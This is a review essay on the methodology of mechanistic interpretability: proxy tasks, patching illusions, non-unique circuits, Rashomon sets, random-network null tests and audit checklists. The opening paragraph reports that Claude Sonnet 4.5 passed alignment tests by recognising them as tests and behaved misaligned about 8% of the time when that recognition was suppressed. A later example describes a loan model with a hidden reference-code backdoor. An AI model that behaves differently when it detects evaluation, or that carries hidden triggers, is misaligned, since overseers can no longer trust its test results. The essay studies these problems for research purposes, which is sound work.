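Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position at the end of 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argues that fully reverse-engineering a network is still far out of reach, and recommends measuring progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them as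 tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The researchers did not need to know whether the model had other ways of recognising a test, although if it did, the true rate could be higher than 8%.

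One objection is that an intervention can control a model through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but it does not affect later layers. The second does affect them, but it is 0 for both names, so the model must be choosing the name with some other component. An analyst takes the activation from a "Mary" prompt and patches it into a "John" prompt, but only along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. This changes the "John" activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number now has a value it never normally takes, and the answer changes. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

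*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that, on the task of choosing between two names, patching one such direction in an MLP layer cut the answer margin by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly raised it. A gap like this is only a warning sign, because patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds that such explanations still predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states its goal. That is true for someone who only wants a way to change the answer, but many people expect an explanation to apply more widely. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that success on a proxy task supports a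 wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question.

The DeepMind team was similarly disappointed. It had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team learned this by testing them on such data, so the objection can be answered on the pragmatic view whenever the proxy task covers the conditions of use, but not for conditions that nobody thought to test.

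### Tightening the criteria until one explanation is left

Some people want an explanation to give them a sense of understanding, which several incompatible explanations may not do. For them, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as preferring the simplest circuit. But they doubt that an analyst should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra component, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that its search ends with a circuit that fails the chosen test if any one component is removed. However, a quite different circuit can have the same property.

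*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit keeps some of these components and sets the rest to zero.

| Test | Full model | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
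| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the model on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest leaves "A only" and "B only" tied, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them does not change the model. Choosing the smallest also discards the only circuit that passes all four tests. Adding interventions works better here, and extra tests can never increase the number of explanations that match perfectly.

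The main objection is that the available tests may not narrow the explanations to one. In the tiny networks, more than one algorithm passed a test that exchanged internal states, a stricter version of the tests in the last two rows. Méloux and colleagues point out a lasting tie in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Even when a decisive intervention exists, it can be hard to find. Finding it was easy with two known components, but in a large network a second pathway may operate only in certain contexts.

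*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition and suggests that different purposes call for different descriptions. This view is persuasive when two explanations differ in level of detail, since both can be true. It does not resolve the conflicts Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and kind of simplification.

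### Reporting every adequate explanation

Another option is to report all the explanations that fit about equally well. This idea comes from the *Rashomon effect*, a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for cases where many different models are about equally accurate (*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, 2026). The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. If the best model has an error of 10% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of up to 11%.

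*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set. It proposes shrinking the set by fixing a list of concepts before training and making every model express its output through them. This approach cannot help with a model that already exists. The model that refused a person's loan is also not an arbitrary choice for that person.

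*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) extends the idea from models to explanations. Each explanation in a *Rashomon explanation set* is close to the true relationship in the data and leads to a nearly optimal predictor when used as an input. To build the set, one language model writes explanations while a fifth of the features are hidden at random, a second uses the explanations to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions. Li repeats this from several paraphrased prompts and combines the results. The method predicted better than existing ones in three applications, including customer churn and patient survival.

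Li's theoretical argument concerns any explanation simpler than the pattern it describes. Suppose its average error exceeds that of the true pattern by at least δ in some region of the data, while their overall errors differ by at most ε₀. If the data shift so that a share λ of new cases comes from that region and the rest are distributed as before, then

excess error ≥ λδ − ε₀

For example, an explanation might be within 1 percentage point of the true pattern overall but 40 points worse for self-employed applicants. If an extra 10% of cases come from this group, its excess error will be at least 0.10 × 40 − 1 = 3 points. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on one explanation everywhere, but it applies equally to Li's combined explanation if that too is a simplification with a weak region.

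The explanations in Li's opening example disagree only about the order of two features of nearly equal importance, so the example is less worrying than it first appears. In simulated credit scores, the true importance of the four features was 37.5 for recent inquiries, 31.25 for length of history, 25 for credit utilisation and 24 for late payments. Explanations of five accurate models all ranked the top two correctly, and only two models reversed the last two. A report could therefore safely name the two most important features.

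The most serious difficulty is Li's assumption that a badly wrong explanation cannot produce a nearly optimal predictor by accident. The circuit experiments make this doubtful for neural networks, where incompatible explanations can predict equally well. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the related point about Rashomon sets in general that different mechanisms can produce exactly the same data, even in unlimited amounts, so collecting accurate predictors does not tell the mechanisms apart. Li makes no causal claims, though, covers only tabular data, and uses "faithful" to mean true to the patterns in the data, not to one model's computation.

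The set of explanations can also be too large to read, as it would be for many of the tiny networks. An analyst could then report what the explanations share and where they disagree. Averaging them is riskier, because in Bensmail's simulation the averaged gene rankings matched none of the underlying models.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it had tested many spots without correcting for their number. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives.

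*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on AI has a similar problem. Heatmaps, circuit searches and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper therefore proposes to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a *null hypothesis*, a stated account of how the result could arise without the claimed mechanism. The simplest test has three steps:

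1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits.
2. Apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Count the copies, k, whose explanations fit at least as well.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. p can fall below 0.05 only with at least 20 copies.

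The paper applies this test to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, identified whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word and survives a pass through random layers. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that training taught those layers anything about grammar.

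Beating a random network still does not make an explanation unique. "A only" and "B only" both match the small network perfectly on ordinary inputs, and collecting more ordinary inputs will never separate them. The paper considers this a deeper problem than chance findings. To expose it, analysts should state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they score errors. The error of an explanation e is then

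L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. The task is *identifiable* if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from harmless relabelling. If several tie, the analyst should report the tie, for example as "either component is sufficient". Reaching a single explanation requires new questions or a narrower class of explanations.

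A sceptic can object that the stated uncertainty covers only the explanations the analyst chose to include, so an analyst could ensure that a favoured circuit ranks first by keeping the list short and selective. The paper acknowledges this problem and asks analysts to disclose the list so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

Such disclosure seems to be rare. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers, chosen to cover four types of method, and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is only weak evidence about the full texts. They want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it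 failed. For patching, one such assumption is that the intervention does not activate a dormant pathway.

### What each use of an explanation requires

The four positions are easier to reconcile once the explanation's intended use is clear. Joshi and colleagues note that steering a model may require only a group of related internal dimensions, while editing one piece of knowledge may require isolating each dimension. The need to search for other reasoning routes also depends on the intended use.

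An explanation doesn't have to be unique to show that a route can produce a behaviour. Suppose engineers want to know whether an email-sorting model could work with only 5% of its connections. If they find a circuit of that size that sorts 98% of emails correctly, that answers the question, even though ten other circuits might do equally well. To claim that the ability came from training, they also need the random-network test.

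An explanation need not be unique to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, but the model must keep using the reasoning route that the explanation describes. Suppose a hospital's model gives patients higher priority when their notes mention chest pain, and this explanation correctly predicts 95% of its decisions. At a second hospital, where staff write "CP" instead, the model relies more on age, and the explanation predicts only 70% of decisions. A sample of notes from the second hospital would have revealed the problem without an exhaustive search for alternative explanations. If no sample is available, knowing the second-best explanation matters more, because it suggests what the model might do instead.

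Deleting one circuit may not remove a behaviour if another circuit can also produce it. Suppose a company's chatbot reveals customers' addresses in 40% of test conversations. Engineers delete the circuit that retrieves addresses, and the rate falls to 2%. But when users ask for delivery directions, a second circuit retrieves the address, and the chatbot reveals it 30% of the time. The engineers should have searched for other circuits and tested other kinds of request. They should also search again after the deletion, since the backup heads in GPT-2 small were hard to detect until researchers removed the name mover heads.

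Suppose a vendor shows a bank that income and debts explain all of a loan model's decisions on 10,000 applications. The model also approves any application that contains a certain reference code, but none of the 10,000 contained it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states that if two accounts agree on all the observable evidence but disagree about the mechanism, no procedure that uses only this evidence can be guaranteed to pick the right one. To assure the bank that no other route exists, the vendor has to search for hidden routes and show that the search works. It could plant different codes in 20 copies of the model and see how many the search finds. Even if the search finds all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to codes similar to the planted ones.

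### What reviewers should check

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for a shared system for checking claims about the insides of networks. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform, which does not yet have users, where researchers could keep reviewing a paper after publication, post failed replications and turn good practice into guidelines. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that readers could see which other claims are undermined if one of these fails.

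They ask reviewers to check whether a study:

- compared its results with random models or scrambled labels
- tested its explanation on held-out data and altered inputs
- reported failures as well as favourable examples
- intervened on the model and did not rely on correlations alone
- repeated the analysis with other prompts, datasets and random seeds
- removed components in several combinations, in case another pathway compensates

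In an illustrative audit, auditors examine an imaginary model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. They reproduce a study's patching results but notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the answer margin, which is the difference between the logits of "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect. For example, if "urgent" and "non-urgent" each have a logit of 1 and a third label, "unclear", has a logit of 2, patching that lowers the logit of "unclear" to 0 doubles the probability of "urgent" from 21% to 42% but leaves the margin at zero.

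Lan and colleagues argue that practical results do not make such checks unnecessary, because someone still has to define a good result and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Some researchers would disagree. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing an audit does not prove a study right, because the audit may have left out an important test.

In the paper's own example, an imaginary hospital wants to know the circuit so that it can retrain or prune only the circuit's components when clinical guidelines change. The auditors check the data, the metric and the reproducibility of the results, but they never look for a second route. If one exists, the hospital could update the circuit it knows about while the model kept applying the old guidelines to some patients through the other route.
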